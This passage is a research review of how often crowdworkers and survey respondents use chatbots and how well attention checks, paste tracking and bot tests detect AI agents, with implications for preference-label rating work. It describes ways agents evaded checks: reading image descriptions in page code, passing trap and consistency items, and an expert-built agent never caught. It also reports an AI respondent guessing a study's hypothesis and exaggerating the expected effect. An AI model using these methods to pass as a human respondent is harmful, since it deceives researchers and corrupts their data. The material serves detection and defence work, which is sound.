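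The classifier gives each text a probability of being machine-written. With a cut-off of 50%, it marked 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as machine-written, and with a cut-off of 98%, it marked 15 (33%). The often quoted range of 33–46% reflects only the choice of cut-off. Because there were so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals around the two figures together span 20% to 61%.

The researchers also recorded every keystroke, copy and paste. Workers pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, and the classifier marked none of the five typed entirely by hand as machine-written. Pasting doesn't prove that someone used a chatbot, because workers often paste in pieces of the abstract and rearrange them. The researchers therefore measured the longest stretch of text that each pasted summary shared with its abstract. In 13 summaries that stretch was less than a tenth of the abstract's length,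 and the classifier marked 10 of the 13 as machine-written. The classifier didn't use the paste data, so this agreement is decent evidence that it was detecting chatbot text.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Every detector misses some people who used a model and wrongly flags some who didn't. Its sensitivity is the share of model users it catches, and its specificity is the share of honest workers it clears. The share of people it flags is therefore

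flagged rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

where prevalence is the true share of model users. Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose 200 of 1,000 workers use a model, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 180 model users and 40 honest workers, or 22% of the total. The formula corrects this to (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.20, the true share. If only 10 of 1,000 workers use a model, the same detector flags 9 of them and about 50 honest workers. The flagged share is then nearly 6%, although only 1% of workers use a model, and about five in six of the flagged workers did not use one.

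The correction needs error rates measured on people like the ones in the study. The Mechanical Turk classifier made so few mistakes on its test set that correcting for them hardly changes the 46% estimate. But the human texts in that set came from the earlier workers, and the only 2023 texts the researchers could identify as honest were the five hand-typed summaries. The classifier cleared all five, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 45%, because a detector with that rate would still clear five honest texts in a row 5% of the time. If the real false-alarm rate had been 20%, the corrected estimate would be about 33%.

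### Asking people not to, and making it harder

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran the same task on Prolific with a larger team that included Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific. They reported the results in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). The final version appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025 with a few changed figures. For example, the first part of the study has 161 workers instead of the draft's 168.

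Those 161 workers received no instructions about language models. The researchers estimated prevalence from the classifier's probabilities in three ways. Counting every summary with a probability above 50% gave 33.3%, averaging the probabilities (after adjusting them to match observed frequencies) gave 35.2%, and applying the correction above gave 35.4%. Of these workers, 53% pasted text, compared with 89% on Mechanical Turk. The classifier marked 55% of the summaries with pasting as machine-written and 9% of those without. Some of the workers in that 9% may have retyped a chatbot's answer. But even if all of them were false alarms, and the classifier wrongly flagged honest workers who pasted text at the same rate, about 27% of workers would still have used a model.

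Three weeks later the researchers randomly assigned 720 new workers to nine groups. A third of the workers got no request about how to write, a third got an indirect request (to summarise the abstract in their own words), and a third got a direct request not to use language models. Within each third, some workers could copy the abstract normally, some saw it as an image, and some had copy-paste disabled. The table shows the average probability from the classifier, with the share of workers who later admitted using ChatGPT in brackets.

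| Request | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy-paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% (15.8%) | 21.5% (10.4%) | 24.1% (4.9%) |
| Indirect | 28.5% (13.2%) | 19.8% (6.6%) | 19.3% (3.6%) |
| Direct | 24.0% (3.0%) | 15.9% (6.6%) | 15.8% (9.1%) |

Combining the direct request with either hurdle cut estimated use from 27.6% to about 16%. Each hurdle lowered use by about seven percentage points on average across the request conditions. Across the hurdle conditions, the direct request lowered it by an average of about six points and the indirect request by about two, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Each group had only about 80 workers, so each group's estimate is rough. Estimated use on the same task with no restrictions was about 35% in the first part of the study and 27.6% here, a larger difference than either hurdle produced on average.

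The direct request reduced workers' admissions of model use much more than it reduced the use the classifier detected. With no hurdle in place, admissions fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. Most of the workers who used a model anyway presumably saw no reason to admit breaking a rule. The researchers also checked for two strict signs of model use, an impossibly fast finish and text that only ChatGPT's web page would have added. These signs identified 31 workers, 11 of whom admitted using a model. If a developer forbids chatbot use and then surveys its raters about it, few will probably admit to it, whether or not the rule worked.

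Workers who said they used ChatGPT often in daily life were the most likely to use a model, by about 19 percentage points. Younger workers were slightly more likely to use one. Knowing that researchers were tracking ChatGPT use on crowd platforms made no detectable difference, so the prospect of measurement doesn't seem to deter workers much.

Machine-written summaries scored better on the usual measure of quality, keeping 40% of the abstract's essential keywords against 31% for human ones. The earlier study that devised this measure had found that it tracked people's ratings of quality, so a requester who paid bonuses for quality would have paid the chatbot users more. The machine-written summaries were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity, against 27.1% for human summaries. Workers who received the direct request kept fewer keywords (a drop of 5.8%), perhaps because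 they feared that copying phrases from the abstract would make their work look machine-written.

The hurdles also remove evidence. If a page blocks pasting, the requester can no longer use pasting to detect who consulted a chatbot, and the workers who get around the block are the hardest to catch. The researchers add that using a model isn't always cheating, since running a spellchecker is also using software to write.

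### A survey on two platforms in 2025

Many paid tasks are less tedious than summarising medical papers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. It had both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. All 250 participants lived in the United States and had approval rates above 98% on their platform. They earned $1.25, or $2.50 for a ten-minute version.

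Xu and Malkin didn't use a text classifier, because survey answers are usually too short for one. Their page recorded keystrokes, pastes, clicks and switches between browser tabs, and they read through everything by hand to find patterns. They settled on these signs that a participant had used a model:

- The participant copied at least ten words of the survey and also pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere.
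- The participant pasted something at least once for every open-ended question. This catches people who photograph the survey for the chatbot instead of copying it.
- The pasted text contained a leftover from a chatbot's page. One participant pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT", the label on a pop-up button, and deleted them before submitting.
- The participant admitted it at the end.

Using these signs, they estimated model use in each group:

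| Survey | Platform | Participants | Suspected of using a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Five minutes, copy-paste disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | At least 27.5%, judged by other signs |

The Prolific groups differed by only a few people. Four of the 50 participants in the basic survey looked suspicious, compared with one in the longer survey and none among those who had agreed to avoid AI. Xu and Malkin call the effect of the request inconclusive, and finding no suspicious participants among 50 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. They still recommend the request because it takes almost no effort to include.

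The gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. But a few operators could account for some of the 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the 49 participants there connected from closely related internet addresses, as people in one office or one person with several accounts would, while nobody on Prolific did.

The difference between the one-third found in 2023 and the 8% on Prolific doesn't show that workers have become more honest, because the two studies used different tasks and different detectors. Summarizing a medical abstract also gives a worker much more reason to use a chatbot than answering a few questions about drones. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used language models on open-ended questions. Those participants may have been reporting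 past habits, whereas Xu and Malkin asked about one survey, and none of their 150 Prolific participants admitted to using a model for it.

#### What the signals were worth

Nobody knew for certain which answers came from a model. Xu and Malkin had tried to collect known cases in a pilot by telling some of 88 student volunteers to use a language model and others not to, but the students behaved too differently from online workers for the data to be used to train a detector. The "LLM responses" that Xu and Malkin compare with human ones are the 46 responses they had identified using their own signs of model use.

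The 46 suspected model users answered differently from the other 153 participants. When Xu and Malkin asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 chose a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the others. Asked the shape of a red ball, the suspected model users mostly wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while the others mostly wrote "round" or "circle". Two researchers who read the answers without the paste data suspected 17.9% of participants, and the paste and self-report signs had also flagged four-fifths of those they suspected.

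The comparison has a weakness that Xu and Malkin don't dwell on. By their percentages, 41 of the 46 suspected model users worked on Mechanical Turk, and 145 of the 153 others worked on Prolific. Any difference between the two groups could therefore be a difference between the platforms. A platform difference is unlikely to explain the preference for Alan Turing in the dinner answers, so those answers probably do come from chatbots. It is less clear why 67.4% of the suspected model users passed a simple multiple-choice comprehension question, against 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin gave the question to three current chatbots, and all three got it right. They guess that the suspected model users used a model for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

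Completion time was a poor signal of model use. Suspected model users took a median of 607 seconds and everyone else took 372, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the 2023 Prolific trial, workers who admitted using ChatGPT finished 21.9% faster than the others. A requester who discards the fastest responses will catch some careless workers but could miss most of the chatbot users. Frequent tab switching was also a weak signal, since people leave a survey for many reasons, and the number of mouse clicks was nearly identical for suspected model users and everyone else.

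#### What blocking paste did to the data

Disabling copy-paste on Mechanical Turk didn't produce honest answers. In that group, 29.4% of participants gave useless responses, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence, or "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. The page recorded no keystrokes for 13.7% of participants, which suggests that they had altered or switched off its code and could paste freely. One answer to the dinner question was 72 words praising Ada Lovelace.

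Xu and Malkin estimated model use at 27.5% or more among workers who were blocked from pasting, based on other traces. Comparing this with the 83.7% found among workers who could paste would overstate the effect of blocking, because the higher figure relied on paste records that were unavailable for the blocked group. Xu and Malkin advise requesters to leave pasting enabled and monitor it. They suspect that blocking would work better with the more conscientious workers on other platforms, though a polite request may be enough for those workers.

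A team at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development came to prefer blocking pasted text. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. For the main study, the team blocked pasting, added checks meant to stop bots, and hid an instruction in white text that only a machine would read. In that study, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% (16 people) followed the hidden instruction by including the word "hazelnut".

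In both studies, the measured rate of language model use depends heavily on how use is defined. The rate of copying and pasting is an upper limit on one way of using a chatbot. Xu and Malkin found at least one copy or paste in 30.7% of their responses but suspected chatbot use in only 23%. Rilla and colleagues offer their figures as an illustration, not a controlled comparison, so the fall from 45% to 4.7% can't be credited to any one measure. They also found identical nonsense in the answers of several participants who had passed every check.

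Prolific now offers its customers a tool of this kind, which monitors more than 15 behaviours, including pasting and tab-switching, while people answer written questions. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.6% and a precision of 98.7%, meaning that 98.7% of the people the tool flagged in testing had used AI. The false-positive rate should carry over to a new group of similar people, but the precision depends on the share of the group that uses models. If the tool catches 90% of model users and 2% of a group use models, about one in four people it flags will not have used one.

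### Software that takes the whole survey

The studies so far mainly looked for people who consult a chatbot while they work. Software can also respond with no person involved, and the political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that such software can pass the usual quality checks. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint led by Gordon and funded by Prolific, examines how often this happens in practice. The researchers recruited 5,200 respondents through 10 platforms and ran a tool that checks whether the respondent's browser looks automated, along with six tests of behaviour.

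The tool flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that it flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk and fewer than 1% of about 4,800 from 12 other companies, which is more companies than the abstract lists. The tool doesn't judge text, although Retraction Watch describes the flagged responses as text that a human probably didn't write. According to Verasight (2026), a survey firm whose respondents were part of the study, the tool looks for automated scripts, AI-driven browser tools, navigation patterns and technical details of the session.

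A figure under 1% can therefore be true even if a third of workers use chatbots on written tasks. A person who reads the survey, asks ChatGPT for an answer and pastes it in is using an ordinary browser. Gordon and his co-authors saw evidence of people doing this on open-ended and difficult questions, at rates consistent with earlier work, and Gordon calls it the more common threat.

#### How far to trust a perfect score

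Before the study, Prolific tested the tool on 125 surveys that software had completed and 124 that humans had completed, and the tool classified all of them correctly. The software was ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and a program that Prolific's own engineers had built to avoid detection, and each took the survey 25 times.

A tool with a false-alarm rate of f clears 124 humans in a row with probability (1 − f)^124, which is still 5% when f is 2.4%. The test therefore rules out only false-alarm rates above roughly 2.4%. (Dividing 3 by the number of people tested gives a quick approximation.) The flagged rate outside Mechanical Turk was lower than that. With 1% flagged, 97.6% specificity and 100% sensitivity, the correction gives an impossible prevalence of −1.4%, so false alarms alone could account for every flagged response. The preprint is good evidence that automated respondents were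 rare on those platforms, but only weak evidence that there were any.

False alarms can only raise the estimated share of automated respondents, so they don't weaken the claim that such respondents are rare. The large study also gives a tighter upper limit on the false-alarm rate than the small test did. If the tool flagged under 1% of some 4,800 mostly human respondents, its false-alarm rate among them can't have been much over 1%. On Mechanical Turk, where the tool flagged 16% of responses, about 14% would still be automated even with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. This assumes that honest people there trigger the tool no more often than the humans in the test, whom Prolific had chosen for their high approval ratings.

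The main weakness in Prolific's claim is that the tool may miss automated respondents. The 125 successful detections came from only five programs, so they show that the tool works on those five but reveal little about whether it would catch others. If it caught only one in ten responses from a new program, a flagged rate of 1% could mean that 10% of responses were automated. Testing the tool on more humans would not show how often it misses automated responses.

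Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate on the study. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome, and that nobody can verify its claims because outside researchers can't test the tool. Two of the authors, including Gordon, work for Prolific, and another used to advise it. The rest are academics who said the company hadn't paid them for their work. Prolific has a reason to keep the details private, since anyone who could test programs against the tool could also tune one to get past it. It could still let independent researchers run a blind trial with programs its engineers have never seen.

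Gordon concludes that the flagged responses came from the kind of simple scripted bots that have bothered survey researchers for decades, mainly because the responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When he and his colleagues ran three modern AI agents through the same survey, the agents beat humans on nearly every measure. His conclusion seems right, but it applies only to the responses the tool caught. A modern agent that the tool missed would have given good answers and been counted among the better humans.

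*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, another 2026 preprint, reports much higher rates. The researchers validated a series of tests on verified humans and three AI agents, then ran surveys on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed the tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of humans who took them in person. This 2.4% is a measured rate, unrelated to the upper limit for Prolific's tool. If the tests caught every agent and people online failed as rarely as people in person, AI agents would make up about 4% to 40% of participants, depending on the platform. But people who are distracted at home are more likely to fail than people sitting in front of a researcher, so some of those failures could be careless humans.

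Researchers have blamed bots for bad human responses before. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2022 paper in which researchers thought that fewer than 3% of their questionnaire responses came from humans and blamed bots for the rest. Later papers attributed most of the bad responses to people. Prolific's chief executive makes a similar case about the present in *The AI agent debate in online research*. Bradley (2026) says that after filtering for quality, a usable respondent cost $8.26 on platforms that recruit their own participants and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to others. Prolific recruits its own participants, so the comparison also promotes its business. The two preprints disagree about how common automated respondents are, but both found large differences between platforms.

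### What researchers do about it

Between August 2025 and March 2026, Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly specialists in language technology. One hundred of them had collected written answers from crowdworkers, often to evaluate the output of models (58) or to train them (38). Of these 100, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. A researcher who saw one suspicious answer in a thousand would count toward the 44, so the share doesn't show how common such answers are. The share also depends on how hard researchers look. Those with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience reported such answers more often (60%) than those with one or two. People who worry about the problem were probably also more willing to fill in a survey about it.

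The 44 researchers mostly relied on their own judgment to detect model use. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 researchers. Only five had used an automated detector. Given the timing results from Xu and Malkin, fast completion seems more useful for finding careless work than for finding chatbot use. Nearly all of the 44 had expected the problem, but ten of those took no precautions, and five of the ten said they hadn't known what to do. Most of the others had warned workers against using models or added attention checks, and about a third had disabled copy-paste.

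They also disagreed about what to do with a suspicious answer. Just over half excluded such answers and about a quarter kept them with a label, while six researchers kept them as if nothing had happened. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, the same number blocked workers, and thirteen took no action. On most platforms a rejection costs the worker money and damages their record. When the evidence is a researcher's feeling that a paragraph sounds like ChatGPT, some of the workers who pay that price will be honest. (Nine of the 155 researchers, incidentally, said that they had used generative AI on the survey itself.)

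A few respondents suggested fairer pay and more meaningful tasks, which would weaken the motive for using a chatbot. The 2023 trial on Prolific can't show whether this works, because everyone in it earned the same hourly rate. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) describes a registered trial with about 3,000 Prolific participants that varies base pay, bonuses, tools that discourage AI use, and penalties for using it. Fieldwork is due to run until the end of December 2026.

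### From written answers to preference labels

Most of this evidence concerns written answers, and the rest concerns software that completes whole surveys. None of these studies estimates how often raters ask a language model which of two replies is better. Velutharambath and colleagues say little is known about how model use varies across types of task. The studies also sampled only crowdworkers or survey participants, whereas much of the feedback developers buy comes from data vendors' contractors, who sometimes have monitoring software on their computers.

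Raters may use language models more or less often for preference labels than for summaries. A rater who only has to click has no writing to avoid, and pasting two replies into a chatbot and reading its verdict may take longer than clicking. But reading two long replies carefully is the slow part of the job, and a chatbot can do it in seconds. Browser tools that send selected text straight to a model, which already existed in 2023, make copying and pasting unnecessary. Xu and Malkin's suspected model users did poorly on the comprehension question, which suggests that people who paste in written answers may click at random on everything else. If so, their preference labels would be noise, which harms a reward model less than many labels reflecting the same machine preference. This evidence is weak because most of those people were on Mechanical Turk, where careless answers were common anyway.

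Model use is also harder to detect in preference labels than in text, because the rater writes nothing for a classifier to check and never needs to paste. A rater who copies two replies into a chatbot and clicks on the one it picks leaves traces of the copying and perhaps of switching tabs, but one who photographs the screen with a phone leaves neither. Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether participants in their own survey had used models for the multiple-choice questions.

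Timing data may not fill the gap, because it has already misled researchers. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, researchers who had suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets because of response-time patterns accept a critic's demonstration that those patterns were insufficient evidence. Asking raters to explain their choices in writing would make paste records useful again, but a rater could still get the verdict from a chatbot and type the explanation themselves.

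If raters copied from models at the summary trial's unrestricted rate of 27.6%, and every copier's model picked the reply that most people like less, copying would reverse the majority on any pair that divides people less sharply than about 69 to 31. At the 15.9% rate that remained after a direct request and a hurdle, this worst case would reverse the majority only on pairs closer than about 59 to 41. Precautions that cut copying this much would thus protect many of the clearer preferences but not the closest ones. Nobody has yet tested whether the same precautions work on raters who only have to click.

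## Attention checks tested against automated respondents

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it properly will answer in a known way. Survey researchers have used these questions for decades to identify careless respondents. Since 2025, several research groups have tested them on automated respondents, which are software agents that complete entire surveys on their own. The agents passed nearly all of the older checks but did worse on newer tests that examine how a respondent produces answers as well as the answers themselves.

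### What each kind of check was built to catch

Requesters use five main kinds of check:

| Kind | Example | Built to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed answer | "Choose 'strongly disagree' for this item" | People who don't read |
| Trap question | "Have you ever visited the moon?" | People who click at random |
| Consistency pair | "I enjoy hard problems", then later "I avoid hard problems" | People who give every item the same answer |
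| CAPTCHA | Distorted letters to type out | Simple scripts |
| Reverse shibboleth | A request to translate a paragraph into Mandarin | Language models, which can do what most people can't |

Researchers validated the older checks by comparing careful people with careless ones. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of these studies. James Abbey and Margaret Meloy found in 2017 that combining different kinds of check catches more inattentive people than relying on one. Franki Kung and colleagues found in 2018 that researchers could use checks without damaging the questionnaires that contain them. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Weiping Pei and colleagues showed that a machine-learning model could learn to answer the checks.

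According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, the best practice until recently was to have people justify their choices in writing, in their own words, because bots could tick boxes but couldn't write a sensible sentence.

Instructed answers, trap questions and consistency pairs measure care because careless people fail them. They can separate people from machines only if machines fail them too. CAPTCHAs are designed to detect machines, but they rely on skills that software used to lack, such as reading distorted letters. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* reports that advanced bots can now solve CAPTCHAs.

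If programs pass attention checks more often than people do, the checks raise the programs' share of the data. Suppose 5% of respondents are programs that pass each check 99.8% of the time, and people pass each check 90% of the time. A requester who requires respondents to pass all five checks will discard about 41% of the people and 1% of the programs, which raises the programs' share to 8%. The data may still be better overall, because the remaining people are more careful than the original group.

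### Westwood's experiment

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent and tested it on a wide range of attention checks. The program reads each question on a survey page, passes it to a language model with a description of an invented person and that person's earlier answers, and enters the model's reply. The main experiments used OpenAI's o4-mini. For each one, Westwood invented 300 people, drawing their age, schooling, income and other traits from census estimates.

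He took 20 attention checks from four published papers. Eight required following an instruction, nine tested reading comprehension, one needed some reasoning, and two asked for a promise to pay attention. The program answered each check as 300 invented people, for a total of 6,000 trials. It failed ten trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and made no mistakes on 18 of the 20 checks.

Accounts of Westwood's study give different numbers of trials. The published abstract, reprinted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), gives 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Press material gives about 43,000, which corresponds to the 43,800 evaluations across all 139 questions in the study. Most of those evaluations weren't attention checks, so the 99.8% pass rate doesn't apply to them.

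404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the agent "evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time", which overstates the result. To save time, Westwood collected the answers directly from the language model instead of having the agent enter them on a web page. He demonstrated the full process separately, but the 6,000 trials show only that the answers were right, not that the agent would have escaped detection by a platform monitoring the browser. The trials also cover only 20 questions, each asked 300 times, so they reveal little about how the agent would handle a new one.

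The program did equally well on trap questions, never claiming to have visited the moon or won a presidential election. When Westwood asked humans to type one number and language models another, o4-mini typed the number meant for humans every time.

The program also passed consistency pairs, since it keeps its earlier answers. On a standard questionnaire about enjoyment of thinking, its answers scored 0.99 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent answers to related items are, where 1 is perfect consistency. Westwood suggests that unnaturally high consistency could reveal that a respondent is a machine.

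#### Questions that people fail

Reverse shibboleths, tasks that are easy for a machine but hard for most people, rarely exposed the program. Westwood gave it six, including writing FORTRAN code and quoting the US Constitution exactly, and it declined 97.7% of the time, as most people would. The task it attempted most often was a calculus problem, in 11.7% of trials. A correct answer to such a question is therefore good evidence of a machine or a person using a chatbot, but a refusal is little evidence either way.

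The program was less convincing as a human on general knowledge. It got 74.8% right when asked for the capitals of US states, which Westwood calls unrealistically high for a typical person. Suresh (2025), in *Two-Faced Social Agents*, found a similar problem in newer models. He had three of them play a series of invented people from richer and poorer backgrounds while answering 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got every question right whichever person they were playing, though their stated preferences about money and careers did change with the person.

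Suresh's models were playing a role and had no particular reason to hide what they could do, so his results are compatible with Westwood's. Together, they suggest that a requester would learn more from how a respondent scores across many moderately hard questions than from one impossible question. That approach takes more of everyone's time, and it is harder to apply to expert raters, whom developers hire because they can answer questions that most people can't.

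#### How many false answers change a poll

Westwood also calculated how many false responses would have changed the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had 1,599 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 false responses, all for the same candidate, would have changed which candidate was ahead. Between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

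The same arithmetic applies to preference labels. If a candidate leads by a share L of n respondents, slightly more than n × L false answers for the rival will reverse the lead. In a poll of 1,599 people, a lead of one percentage point is 16 people, and a lead of about 3.3 points is 52 people.

These numbers are small partly because the race was close. Chance alone typically moves the gap between two candidates in a poll of this size by about 40 people, so it could have reversed leads of 10 to 52 people. Averaging several polls mostly cancels these sampling errors, but not false answers that favor one candidate. Westwood simulated an attacker who reached five of ten polls and found that fewer than 30 false answers in each sample of 1,500 could make a narrow lead in the average look like a tie.

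The calculation assumes that the false answers get into the sample. Westwood notes that an attacker would have to create accounts and then get the polling company to select them, and that polls recruiting people by postal address are probably immune.

A program can also bias results without anyone telling it to. Westwood gave the program an experiment testing whether people are more willing to support a US military strike on a non-democracy than on a democracy. When he asked what the study was about, it identified the expected result in more than 84% of trials. The gap in support was also 22 points larger in its answers than in those of the original human participants. In rating work, a similar program might guess from the instructions which reply is expected and favour it. Buying more labels wouldn't fix this error, because the labels would share it. Nobody has tested for this in preference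 labels.

### Weak models and the structure of the page

Westwood used a strong commercial model, while Panda and colleagues used three models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B) small enough to run on one machine with 20 gigabytes of graphics memory. They built a mock survey with a page of written questions and a page of image questions, and put one attention check on each page. They ran each model through the survey 200 times, for 600 runs in total, and in half of the runs they instructed the model to answer everything before moving on.

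The models passed both attention checks every time, even though one check used images and none of the three models can process them. In the mock survey, as on many websites, the page's code contained written descriptions of the pictures, and the models read those instead.

Panda and colleagues then replaced the descriptions with meaningless labels and repeated the experiment. They also tried three models that can process images, but only Qwen2.5-VL-7B ever finished the survey.

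| | Image attention check, original page | Image attention check, descriptions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only models | 100% | Much lower, near the 50% expected from guessing |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can see images | Nearly perfect | Still high |

Removing the descriptions therefore stopped the agents that couldn't interpret images but not the one that could. On the other image questions, the Qwen model's accuracy fell, though much less than that of the text-only models. Since the defence only helps against models that can't interpret images, it will become less useful as more agents can. Blind respondents also use software that reads the descriptions aloud, so a survey without them may exclude real people.

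Panda and colleagues did not change the written text. It is hard to see what an equivalent defence for text would be, because respondents must be able to read the instructions, and a language model can read any text a person can.

### Tests that separated people from agents

The previous section described estimates of how common agents are from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. That study, now published in *PNAS*, is also the most careful test of the checks. The researchers gave 12 tests to 211 people who took the survey in person, so they knew these respondents were human. They gave the same tests to three commercial agents (ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Manus) and to several agents built to avoid detection.

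Five tests worked, meaning that fewer than 2% of the people failed each one, while more than 40% of runs by commercial agents with basic instructions did. According to *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, the five were:

- measurements of typing, such as speed, rhythm and pasting
- a reverse shibboleth in several parts
- a hidden instruction to choose a particular option
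- a hidden instruction to write particular text
- reCAPTCHA v3, a version of Google's CAPTCHA that scores a visitor's behaviour in the background

None of the tests that worked was an ordinary attention check or a trap question. Both people and agents passed some of the seven tests that didn't work, and more than 16% of the people failed the others. A researcher who used one of those harder tests without first trying it on known humans could mistake people for bots.

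Every commercial agent with basic instructions failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 2.4% of the people. When the researchers gave the agents an extended version of Westwood's instructions, the tests caught every run in which the agent worked alone. Independent experts then built six more agents without knowing what the tests were, and the tests caught all six.

A seventh expert had full knowledge of the tests and could practise on the survey, and the tests never caught this expert's agent. It skipped reCAPTCHA because the expert didn't want to break the browser's rules. The agent took 22.5 minutes to finish a survey that people finished in 8.2, and each run cost $6.23, while a participant earned $1. The researchers conclude that nobody could make money this way, and that requesters should keep their tests secret and change them often.

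Agents also evaded detection more often with human help. When a person assisted ChatGPT Atlas, the tests caught only 66.7% of runs, though the researchers suspect a flaw in the survey's design lowered this figure. A person working with an agent may resemble a dishonest rater more closely than an agent working alone.

### Whether a capable agent is evidence of contamination

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's article claimed too much and conflated three cases. People can use a language model to help with their own answers. A person can give an agent a link to a survey, and the agent can complete it. Or agents can hold accounts in a survey company's panel and take survey after survey with no human involved.

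Critics of Westwood's study say he showed that an agent can pass quality checks but wrote as if he had shown that agents can get onto real platforms in large enough numbers to affect results, which is much harder. Companies such as Prolific keep a long record of each account, check devices, and look for unusual patterns across many surveys. An agent that passes one quality check would still have to build up a believable history without being caught by these safeguards. The critics call for experiments in which agents try to do this on real platforms at that scale.

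Rothschild and colleagues submitted the reply to *PNAS* on 27 February 2026, and published it unchanged after the journal rejected it on 22 May. The rejection doesn't show that the argument is wrong, since journals turn down short replies for many reasons. *PNAS* had awarded Westwood's article a 2025 Cozzarelli Prize, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). In the reply, Rothschild and colleagues disclose ties to Prolific, where Gordon works and which David Rothschild used to advise. Prolific sells access to the kind of panel that they defend.

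Their central point is right, whatever their interests. Showing that software can complete a survey doesn't show how often it does, which is what the rates in the previous section measure. Westwood doesn't really dispute this. He writes that he does "not contend that synthetic respondents dominate online survey panels", although the word "existential" in his title suggests they do. The team behind the 12 tests also gives the reply some support. They checked how the platforms with low failure rates enrol people and concluded that the procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching agents in large numbers.

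The reply also argues, less convincingly, that nobody can validate Westwood's central claims because he withheld his code. According to his manuscript, the code for generating and analysing the answers is public, and he held back only the scripts that submit answers to a survey site. Others can therefore rerun the attention checks, but not the part that might evade a platform's monitoring. The complaint still has some force, because the withheld scripts matter most to the reply's own argument.

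The reply also calls methods for detecting and reducing chatbot use well established, citing the Prolific trial by Veselovsky and colleagues, who include Gordon and Rothschild. Even with the best combination of precautions in that trial, about one worker in six used a model.

### From surveys to rating work

If an agent can pass a published battery of attention checks, a rater's perfect record on similar checks is weak evidence that a person did the work. The rates of automation found on survey platforms are harder to apply to raters, because they come from tasks that take a few minutes and pay a dollar or two. Mechanical Turk, which had by far the highest rates, also announced that it would take no new customers from the end of July 2026. Rating work takes longer, vendors often vet the people who do it, and the same raters come back day after day. Each of these differences makes automation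 more likely in some ways and less likely in others.

Longer tasks give a vendor more typing and browsing to examine, but they also pay more. The agent that beat every test cost $6.23 a run, so it lost money on a $1 survey. A person needed 8.2 minutes for the same survey, which means an agent at that price would break even on work that pays about $46 an hour. Parts of the market may be close to that rate, based on Lambert's estimate that some human labels cost buyers more than ten dollars each, although the rater receives only part of the price. Agents are also likely to get cheaper.

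Vetting makes it harder for one stranger to open many accounts, but it does much less to stop a vetted worker from handing the job to an agent. This is the second of three cases that Rothschild and colleagues describe. The agent doesn't need to fake an account history, because the worker already has a real one. So Rothschild and colleagues' argument that agents would struggle to establish themselves inside a panel offers little reassurance about raters who are already in one.

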